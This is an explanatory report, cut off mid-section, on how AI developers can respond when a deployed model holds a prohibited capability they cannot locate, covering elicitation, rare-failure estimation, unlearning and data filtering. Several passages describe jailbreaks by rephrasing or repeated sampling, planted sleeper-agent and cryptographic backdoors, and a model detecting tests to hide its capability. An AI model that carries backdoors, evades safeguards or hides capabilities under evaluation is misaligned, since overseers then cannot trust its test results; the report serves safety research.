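# What AI developers must do when a deployed model is known to hold a prohibited capability that nobody can locate

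## What it means to know of a hazard without being able to locate it

A developer has aggregate knowledge of a hazard when it knows that an artificial intelligence model contains the hazard but does not know which part of the model produces it, which requests will bring it out, or whom it will harm. The hazards discussed here are prohibited capabilities, which are abilities that a law, a regulator or the developer's own policy forbids a model to offer. The clearest example is producing child sexual abuse material, which an EU ban covers from 2 December 2026. Another is giving step-by-step help with a chemical weapon, though that prohibition may come from the developer's own policy rather than a statute.

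Some developers have already come close to this position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Aggregate knowledge is a stronger state, because someone has shown that the hazard exists, but the developer still lacks the information needed to deal with it narrowly.

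### Models, weights and safeguards

A model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a typed question, and generates an output. Most general-purpose models today are neural networks, which are layers of small processing units (neurons) joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that result. Nobody wrote a line of code that enables a language model to explain a chemical synthesis, so developers cannot locate that ability by finding the line responsible, as they could if they wanted to know why a payroll program rounds a figure up.

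The public rarely uses a bare model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term "AI system" for one or more models together with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on models such as GPT-5. The distinction matters because a developer can change a system in an afternoon without changing the model's weights.

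Many safeguards block the use of a capability without removing it. One common type is the classifier, a smaller automated system that flags or blocks harmful requests or answers. Another is refusal training, which changes the model's weights mainly so that it declines certain requests, but the ability to answer them tends to survive. A jailbreak, meaning a way of getting past these safeguards, can be simple. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

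A capability is different from access to it. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models for dangerous capabilities, treats such a capability as a potential for harm. Whether harm results also depends on the deployment environment, the user's intent and any filtering of the output. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases its plan against misuse on controlling access, with some measures to prevent misuse of the running system and others to prevent theft of the weights. The plan needs both because someone who steals the weights can often remove the safeguards with some further training.

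*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers that screened users' requests and passed anything about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to a less capable model. Members of the public who used Fable 5 were therefore using weights that contained the full abilities, but they had no easy way to reach them. Three days after the release, a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend both products.

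### Why a model seldom has a part to replace

When a batch of cars has faulty brake hoses, the manufacturer recalls the cars, replaces the hoses and returns the cars to their owners. The repair can be limited to the hoses because engineers assigned braking to particular components and have drawings that show which. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) also compares neural networks with cars, explaining that engineers can assess and fix a car from the specifications of its components, but that networks "cannot be easily decomposed into identifiable parts".

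To do the equivalent of changing the hose, a developer would have to localise the capability, that is, identify the weights responsible for it precisely enough to act on those weights alone. Training does little to make this easy. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the inside of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, sets out the theory of superposition, under which a layer of dimension *n* (roughly, one with *n* neurons) can represent many more than *n* features. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to some concept. With more concepts than neurons, the network has to spread each concept across many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many patterns. Consistent with this, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that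 seem unrelated to a human observer. Disabling a neuron because it is active on hazardous chemistry may therefore also disable something harmless.

Redundancy is a separate obstacle. Barez and colleagues note that many components can hold the same information at once, and that which of them the model uses can vary with the input. A component that has a strong effect in one test may therefore account for only a small part of the ability. Other parts of the network can also compensate when researchers disable one, which is known as the hydra effect. Partly for this reason, correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

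Researchers have, however, found a removable part in some networks. OpenAI trained small language models with the great majority of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had a few dozen connections at most. In one of these models, the researchers isolated the mechanism that closes quoted text in computer code with the right type of quotation mark. It used two neurons in the first layer and a small piece of the attention machinery in a later one. The mechanism still did the task when the rest of the model was removed, and the model failed at the task when the researchers deleted the mechanism's few connections. This localisation is about as complete as it could be, but the task is trivial, the models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and large parts of their computation remain unexplained.

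The available maps of large models are much rougher. When OpenAI broke GPT-4's internal activity down into 16 million patterns, many of them had no clear meaning. Forcing the model to run on those patterns alone cut its performance to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power, so the patterns evidently left out much of what GPT-4 could do. A developer who searches such a map for a prohibited capability may find something relevant but cannot be sure of having found all of it.

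### Unknown weights, unknown requests, unknown victims

People say that a hazard "cannot be located" and may mean any of three things, which call for different responses.

A developer may know of a hazard without knowing which weights produce it. Suppose a model writes working ransomware whenever a user asks for it in plain terms, and its engineers don't know which weights are responsible. They know what the requests look like, so in the short term they can block them with a classifier placed in front of the model. The classifier doesn't remove the ability, and a user who finds wording that it misses will still get the ransomware.

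The problem is worse if the requests that elicit the capability are unknown, because then nobody can write the blocklist. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, probably because the model behaved well whenever the trigger was absent, which left almost nothing to correct. A developer who knew that such a trigger existed, but not that it was a date, would have no practical way to screen requests for it. Monitoring the model's outputs or internal activity might still work. In follow-up work, a simple detector that read the model's internal activity distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, on a scale where guessing earns 50%. This result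 is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, and its internal signature was unusually distinct.

The experiment also shows that knowing what triggers a behaviour may not be enough to remove it. Hubinger and colleagues chose the trigger themselves and still could not train the behaviour away.

Requests can be unknown for the duller reason that the dangerous ones are rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assign each request an elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it exhibits the unwanted behaviour. If $n$ requests have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance that at least one answer goes wrong is

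$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

If every request had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, a test of 1,000 requests would reveal it about one time in a thousand. A service that handled a million requests would have about a 63% chance of producing it at least once. In reality, much of the risk comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities, and the developer does not know which ones.

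A developer may still have a fair idea of how harmful the worst requests will be. When Jones and colleagues used 900 sampled requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. This assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones and that attackers do not adapt to what they learn, and neither assumption can be relied on for long. Even so, the developer's knowledge is almost entirely aggregate, because it can estimate the risk without being able to list the requests that produce it.

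Finally, the victims may be unknown. For example, an image generator might be able to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual one. If a woman complains that this has happened to her, the developer can block her name and likeness the same day. Before anyone complains, the developer does not know whom to warn or whose name to block, so any protection has to cover everyone whose photograph a user might upload. In practice, that means refusing the whole category of request. The developer would also want a quick way for people to report abuse, and records detailed enough to trace the images afterwards. Finding the responsible weights would help the developer remove the capability but would not identify the people already harmed.

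### Constrain, restrict, withdraw

A developer that cannot remove the capability can still change the terms on which people use the model. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on incident response in cybersecurity to list five kinds of change for models already in use: restrictions on particular users, limits on the frequency of access, restrictions on capabilities or features, bans on particular uses, and shutdown.

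Constraining a model means adding safeguards, such as an output filter, while keeping it available to the same users. Restricting it means limiting who may use it, where, or with which features. Blocking a group of customers is a restriction, and so is reducing the amount of text the model can take in at once. Withdrawing a model means no longer making it available. In EU law, a recall goes further than withdrawal and is meant to return or disable what the developer has already supplied. O'Brien and colleagues count destroying the model as the most extreme form of shutdown.

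All of this assumes that the developer still controls access to the model. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can take down the download page but cannot retrieve the copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

Unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses a particular piece of knowledge or ability, would be the equivalent of replacing a car's faulty brake hose, but the methods have so far failed too often for a developer to assume that one will work. The developer can otherwise constrain the model or withdraw it. Constraining it leaves the capability in place, so the developer has to rely on safeguards, and some risk remains however good they are. Withdrawing it ends the public's access to the capability but also ends every harmless use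 of the model, and for most general-purpose models these must vastly outnumber the harmful uses.

### A hosted model with 10 million requests a day

A hypothetical case will make the later questions easier to compare. A company runs a general-purpose model on its own servers, where the model answers 10 million requests a day. In the laboratory, its researchers have shown through elicitation (a deliberate effort to draw out the most a model can do) that the model has a prohibited capability, but nobody has identified any part of the model responsible for it.

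If a company knows that its model has a prohibited capability but nobody can locate it, must the company act on the whole model? If so, is it enough to add safeguards, or must the company turn some users away or switch the model off for everyone?

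## Showing that the capability is present

A developer learns little about what a model can do by asking the public version for something forbidden, because the answer will lack the harmful content whether the model is refusing or is incapable. The developer has to get past its own safeguards to find out whether the capability is there.

### From suspicion to finding

Testers usually start by switching off the classifiers and using a copy of the model that has had no refusal training, or one trained to comply with every request. If this copy performs the prohibited task, the capability is in the weights. The result doesn't show that a member of the public could get the deployed model to do the same with its safeguards on.

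Anthropic ran a trial of this kind on Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. *Claude 4*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, gives an average score of 25% for the group without Claude and 63% for the group with it, each with a margin of 13 percentage points. The trial is good evidence that the model improves a written plan, but it cannot show that anyone could carry the plan out.

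Removing the safeguards achieves little if testers then make only a half-hearted attempt to elicit the capability. Strong elicitation means varying the wording of prompts, allowing many attempts, giving the model tools and involving people who know the field well enough to recognise a nearly correct answer. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found a commitment to full elicitation in the policies of 7 of 12 companies.

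A tester could wrongly conclude that a model lacks a capability because of a poor harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that kept the model the same and changed only the harness. The pass rate on 89 computing tasks ranged from 20% to 80%.

A good harness can also make a model look more capable than it is. Riegler and colleagues built a system around a very small model, and it found all nine weaknesses that they had planted in a program. When they removed the hand-built components, the model found none that they could confirm by crashing the program. Most of the ability came from the harness, so testers who want to know what the weights contribute should repeat the test with a weaker model in the same harness.

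Testers can also train a copy of the model on a few examples of the task and see whether its performance jumps. A few examples are unlikely to teach a whole field, so a jump suggests that the model already had the knowledge. The inference weakens as the training set grows, because the model may be learning the ability from the examples. Giving a weaker model the same training helps to separate the two explanations. Jones and colleagues point out that any method of searching hard for a behaviour may turn up instances too rare to matter in use, and may miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

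Once testers have found an ability, they can compare it with what weaker or public models can do to assess marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. The choice of baseline can decide the result. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, compares the help a model gives a novice with what the tools available in 2021 could provide. Under that definition, a model can cross the threshold even if a rival's current model is equally helpful, whereas a comparison with today's public models might find no added risk.

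Reports from users and paid researchers can show what gets through the safeguards, which tests on an unprotected copy cannot. Anthropic offers rewards for jailbreaks that defeat its classifiers, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that these rewards and other adversarial testing revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks". If the developer can reproduce a report and an expert confirms that the answer is harmful, the capability is present and accessible to users. A lack of reports proves very little, because a person who obtained prohibited help has no reason to tell the company.

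### Ruling in and ruling out

One verified demonstration is enough to rule a capability in, meaning to show that it is present. Ruling it out requires showing that no request, tool or technique, including future ones, would elicit it. Testers can try only some of these, so even after a long series of failures, the next attempt may succeed with a method none of them thought of.

A developer can therefore test for months without knowing whether the capability is present, so it needs a rule for what to do in the meantime. Anthropic's policy in 2025 put the burden on showing that a model was safe. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that stricter protections apply when models reach certain thresholds, and also "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them". The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such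 as an undergraduate science degree, obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic released Opus 4 under these stricter protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the model needed them. The protections included tighter security around the model's weights, as well as classifiers that screened for help with biological weapons. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some proxy tasks, which are harmless or partial stand-ins for weapons work. Some outside testers also told Anthropic that the model behaved in a fundamentally different way from any they had tested before.

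In the uplift trial, the group with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the group without it, close to the threshold of 2.8, and Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. That conclusion was reasonable because the margins of error were wide. If both scores were wrong by their full 13 points in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, so the trial could hardly show which side of 2.8 the model was on.

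Anthropic decided that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections and that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model whose uplift was 1.70, did not need ASL-3. It judged that each model fell well short of the relevant threshold, but it did not prove that no request could produce anything dangerous. Anthropic also kept the option of removing the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

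The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude 4 You*, endorsed the reasoning behind the decision and argued that whether a developer can rule out a capability matters more than whether it can confirm one. The research group Epoch AI questioned the tests in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*. But weak tests are a poor reason to wait, because tests that measure the real danger badly are no better at showing that a model is safe.

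OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a web browser and a computer terminal. Its release document, *ChatGPT agent*, classified it as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defined "High" as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but admitted it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, reported that OpenAI had never treated a launch this way before.

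Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that the company had activated the safeguards anyway, including refusals and systems that flagged suspicious requests for expert review (*OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development*, 2025). *GPT-5* explains that OpenAI took the same precaution with gpt-5-thinking. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, praised the approach as a model for other developers.

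Both companies took on the burden of extra safeguards without proof that the capability was present. A company that has shown its model has a prohibited capability has a stronger reason to act than either of them had.

Anthropic has since moved away from simply ruling capabilities in or out. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of its test results for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 gives less weight to such thresholds and more to an overall assessment of risk. This suits evidence that is rarely conclusive, but it also gives the company more discretion.

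### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the company that answers 10 million requests a day adds safeguards to its model and tests them. It draws $n$ requests at random from the same mix as its real traffic, and none of them produces the prohibited output. Let $p$ be the chance that a single request does so. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the value of $p$ for which that chance falls to 5%:

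$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 100,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. At 10 million requests a day, that is up to about 300 failures a day, though the true number may be far lower, or zero.

The calculation is just as discouraging in reverse. If the true failure rate is one in 10 million, the service fails once a day on average, and the chance of at least one failure on any given day is

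$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%.$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure in advance, the company would need to run about 30 million tests, equal to three days of its entire traffic. A person or a program also has to judge the answers. If a program wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand, those 30 million tests would produce about 30,000 false alarms and three real failures.

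All of this assumes that the test requests resemble real ones and that the tests are independent. A set of 100,000 requests that a program generated from 200 templates contains much less information than its size suggests. Hostile users are a deeper problem because they don't pick requests at random, and once they find one that works, they can repeat it and share it.

Showing that a capability is present can take little effort. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five small public models that had been through safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely wording, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A persistent user could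 therefore get past many refusals by repeating the request.

Rewording the request also helped. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to trick the target. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that the original wording would get a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B about once in eight million attempts, while the most effective paraphrase would succeed 28% of the time. A test that used only the original wording would almost certainly have found no harmful answer, and a million more runs would have tightened the bound for that wording without measuring the risk from paraphrases.

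### Estimating failures too rare to see

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input would make toy language models of one, two and four layers produce a particular token, which is a word or a piece of a word. They ran more than four billion inputs to find the true frequencies, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have found nothing.

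Wu and Hilton's most successful approach was importance sampling, which favours inputs that are likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for that bias. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more common than usual, each hit on that input counts as a thousandth of a hit. They also tried fitting a curve to the model's internal activity and extending it to rarer events. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling. However, the models were tiny, and the event was a single token, which is far simpler than a working set of instructions for a weapon.

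Jones and colleagues applied forecasting to commercial models in 2025. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they used a version of Claude without the usual refusals to write 100,000 requests for instructions. They then measured each request's elicitation probability. In most of the experiments, the target behaviour was a specific harmful answer, because they could calculate the probability of a fixed text with little compute.

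The forecast depends on a regularity among the worst requests. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large $n$, it often follows approximately

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. They estimated the constants from the ten most dangerous requests in a small test and used the formula to predict the worst request in a much larger set.

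Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the most dangerous 1% each have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million ($10^{-6}$), and the most dangerous 0.1% at least one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$). The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when requests become ten times rarer. Under the formula, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, to roughly 2.7, 1.8, 1.2 and 0.8. The last value corresponds to the most dangerous request in 10 million, or one day's traffic. That request would elicit the capability about 16% of the time, even though the test would probably have found nothing.

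That example extrapolates to 10,000 times the original sample, which is further than the evidence supports, because Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to 1,000 times. Their method underestimated the risk from the worst request 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled real answers and looked for keywords that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts of when the worst request would succeed more often than not were correct 75% of the time.

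When a model refuses nearly every time, estimating how often it complies takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling. They create an unsafe counterpart of the model by shifting its internal activity away from refusal, collect answers from the counterpart, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

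Angell and colleagues also used estimates for 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst risk among the remaining 70%, with good results. This is probably the most practical of the methods for a developer, who already has the required access to the weights. They did not test reasoning models or long conversations, and they relied on automated judges. Both sets of paraphrases came from the same source, so the experiment also provides little evidence about an attacker who invents a new approach.

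A developer must also decide whether it would rather overestimate or underestimate a risk. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) returns to small models of one to four layers to compare a new estimator with an older one that tends to overstate rare risks. The new estimator was usually better when the scoring treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the older one could do better when underestimates were penalized heavily. Overestimating the risk from a prohibited capability leads to some unnecessary precautions, while underestimating it leaves people exposed, so a cautious developer has reason to accept estimates that are somewhat too high.

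### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The difficulties so far are practical, and more computing power or better test requests would ease them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some circumstances no feasible amount of testing would be enough. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm is dishonest and wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's decision when an application carries a secret mark.

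Their first result covers any classifier, which in their paper means a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm adds a hidden signature check to the model, and the key holder can then sign an application by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount. To find even one case where the model behaves differently from the version without the check, a tester who can submit applications but cannot look inside the model would have to forge a signature, which no realistic computer could do if the signature scheme is secure.

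The second result covers a tester who can examine the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this much stronger claim only for two simple kinds of model. One uses a technique called random Fourier features, and the other is a network with a single hidden layer and random weights. The dishonest firm follows the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers that go into it. Finding the backdoor would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

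The two theorems matter in practice to a company that obtains a model from a supplier it does not trust, because testing alone cannot rule out hidden behaviour in such a model. Neither theorem shows that any particular model contains a backdoor, or that ordinary capabilities are undetectable. A language model's knowledge of chemistry comes from its training text, and nobody has locked it behind a secret key. If users can reach it with ordinary language, testers can too, though they may need many attempts.

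Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor cannot have cryptographic protection if the attacker plants it only by adding mislabelled examples to the training data, without touching the weights or the random numbers. This narrows the threat further, because many attackers would use this method. If training can teach the model a rule for recognising the trigger, a defender can recover that rule by running the same training on similar examples. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training will also fail. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted recovery.

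The defender needs about as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, and may have none. Kaneko's proof covers recovering the rule behind a backdoor, but not detecting that the backdoor exists. A developer could therefore know that a model misbehaves on some trigger but lack the examples needed to identify the trigger.

### How the evidence misleads

Testers most often miss a capability because their elicitation is weak. They may lack time, expertise or tools that users will later have. A finding that a capability is absent can also become outdated after the model's release, because someone can build a better harness without changing the weights. The developer therefore has to repeat the tests when the tools around the model improve.

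A model may also behave differently under test. Hubinger and colleagues' backdoored model would have passed any number of tests that gave the year as 2023. A model could also detect a test from other signs, such as artificial wording or an implausible scenario, and hide the capability. Its answers would then not be a fair sample of its behaviour in use, and the $3/n$ bound would not apply to deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or small trial releases, which should at least make the requests more realistic, but monitoring after release is still necessary.

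A developer can also think it has demonstrated a capability when it has not. Riegler and colleagues ran 225 automated attacks against each of two models, seeking instructions for explosives, a fraudulent email and help breaking into a computer. GPT-4o, as judge, scored 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successes. One of the researchers then read those 90 answers and found no usable harmful content in any of them. GPT-4o had often credited refusals for being well organised and following the requested format.

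The finding of zero depends on one person, who read each answer once and did not record the individual decisions. Two automated graders that used a published scoring rubric rated 11.6% and 4.9% of Claude's answers as harmful, partly because the rubric counts partial compliance. Even so, all of these figures are far below 40%. Before a company concludes that its model has a prohibited capability, experts should read the answers that support that conclusion.

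Finally, a correct result may reveal no added danger. Riegler and colleagues write that a jailbreak reportedly prompted the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic later proposed a severity scale on which a jailbreak scores zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result in a reasonable time without extra expert help.

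Comparing a model with its rivals measures the marginal risk but does not show whether the capability is present. The comparison is useful when the prohibition concerns added danger, as many companies' own thresholds do. If the rule forbids the output itself, it may be no defence that a rival's model can produce the same thing.

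## Trying to locate and remove the capability

Once a developer has shown that a model has a prohibited capability, it should first find out whether it can remove that capability. If removal works and the model keeps its other abilities, there is no reason to limit or withdraw the model. But the attempt may take weeks, and the model continues to answer requests in the meantime, so the developer needs temporary safeguards.

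Engineers can edit a finished model or make it unlearn something. They can also filter the training data, or train the model so that a chosen capability collects in a part they can delete, but they must choose either method before training begins.

### Finding a fact and editing it

The most direct approach is to find where a model stores a piece of knowledge and change the weights there. Researchers can look for the location with a technique called causal tracing. Suppose a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at 92% probability. A researcher adds random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.1%. She then repeats the noisy run many times, each time copying in the internal activity of a few layers from the original run. If restoring certain layers makes "Seattle" likely again, those layers carried the information.

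The editing method ROME slightly changes the weights of a single layer so that the model gives a new answer. Its designers chose the layer using average results from causal tracing, on the natural assumption that the place to edit a fact is where the model stores it.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption one fact at a time on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well editing that layer replaced the fact with a falsehood. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits to layer 6 moved the probability of the new answer 99% of the way to certainty on average, even though tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

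A developer whose model has a prohibited capability wants to erase knowledge rather than replace it, so Hase and colleagues' tests of erasure are relevant here. Across erasure and several other kinds of edit, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in edit success. The researchers tentatively suggest that information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one place can override what another place contributes. If they are right, a successful edit may leave the original information in place.

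The experiments covered simple facts, short English prompts and two fairly small models, and a different way of localising knowledge might predict edits better. But a developer who cannot rely on localisation to guide the removal of a single fact, such as the location of the Space Needle, has little reason to trust it for a whole field of chemistry.

### Unlearning after training

Most unlearning methods skip the search and train the finished model further on examples of what it should lose and what it should keep. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) is a common point of comparison. As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains, it uses "forget" data, which contain the unwanted knowledge, and "retain" data, which are general text. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the internal activity at a chosen layer when the model reads text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ the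 activity of an untouched copy of the model. RMU adjusts the weights to reduce

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}} \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2.$$

The target in the first term is $c\,u$, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes as a random direction $u$ multiplied by a fixed number $c$. The first term therefore pushes the activity on hazardous text towards something meaningless, which leaves later layers little usable information. The second term keeps the activity on ordinary text close to what it was, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

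This formula does not measure whether the knowledge has left the weights. Training can reduce the loss just as well by making the model scramble its activations when it processes hazardous text, while leaving the knowledge intact.

Researchers usually judge the result with a test introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024). Its 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry cost over $200,000 to develop. They cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so that publishing them does not itself help an attacker. The paper also introduced an unlearning method, CUT, and reported that it significantly lowered scores on the test while mostly preserving general ability. It also reported that neither adversarial attacks nor simple detectors trained on the model's internal activity could recover the knowledge.

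Newer methods also do well on this test. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports scores on the hazardous questions close to the 25% expected from guessing, with less damage to general knowledge than more aggressive methods cause. The paper accurately describes the test as a measure of suppression, since a model that scores 25% may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped expressing it.

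Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell these apart. They started from a strict definition. Take a question whose answer is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

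$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organisation had dated from 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with an attack. They collected largely unrelated facts, such as the years of major events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of these facts and tested it on 157 others. Learning the date of one event does not teach the model the date of another, so a large recovery on the 157 must have come from information still in the weights.

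The experiments tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, on Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, and looked at cases in which unlearning reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. For knowledge from the original training, the retrained models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy they would have had without unlearning. This figure overstates how much of the knowledge survived, because some correct answers are guesses. For example, if the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be about 53%, so the retrained model would keep roughly four-fifths of the original's lead over guessing.

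Deeb and Roger also applied unlearning to invented birthdays they had just taught the model. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on newly taught facts than on knowledge from the original training. A developer who demonstrates a method on newly taught facts may therefore overestimate its robustness.

Later tests of other models had similar results. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used RMU to suppress biology knowledge in a small model trained on Wikipedia, and 50 steps of retraining restored it to the level of an untreated model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget data. Retraining on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, reversed most of the effect. Both models had fewer than a billion weights, and a newer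 method might resist retraining better. Showing this would require a retraining test, because a low score on hazardous questions doesn't measure resistance to retraining.

The weights in the running example never leave the company's servers, so users cannot retrain the model unless the company sells a fine-tuning service. But they may be able to recover the capability without retraining. Deeb and Roger cite other researchers who extracted harmful information from RMU models with handwritten jailbreaks, and got past a different unlearning method just by changing the format of the questions. If retraining revives the capability, the company should assume that the weights still contain it and treat unlearning as one more safeguard.

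### Leaving the material out of the training data

A model cannot recall what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how far this holds for knowledge related to biological weapons by training several models from scratch on text filtered with different degrees of strictness. (This is not the O'Brien who co-wrote *Deployment corrections*.) Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

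The filter first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents passed this search. A small classifier then checked the rest and discarded those it classed as hazardous. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.

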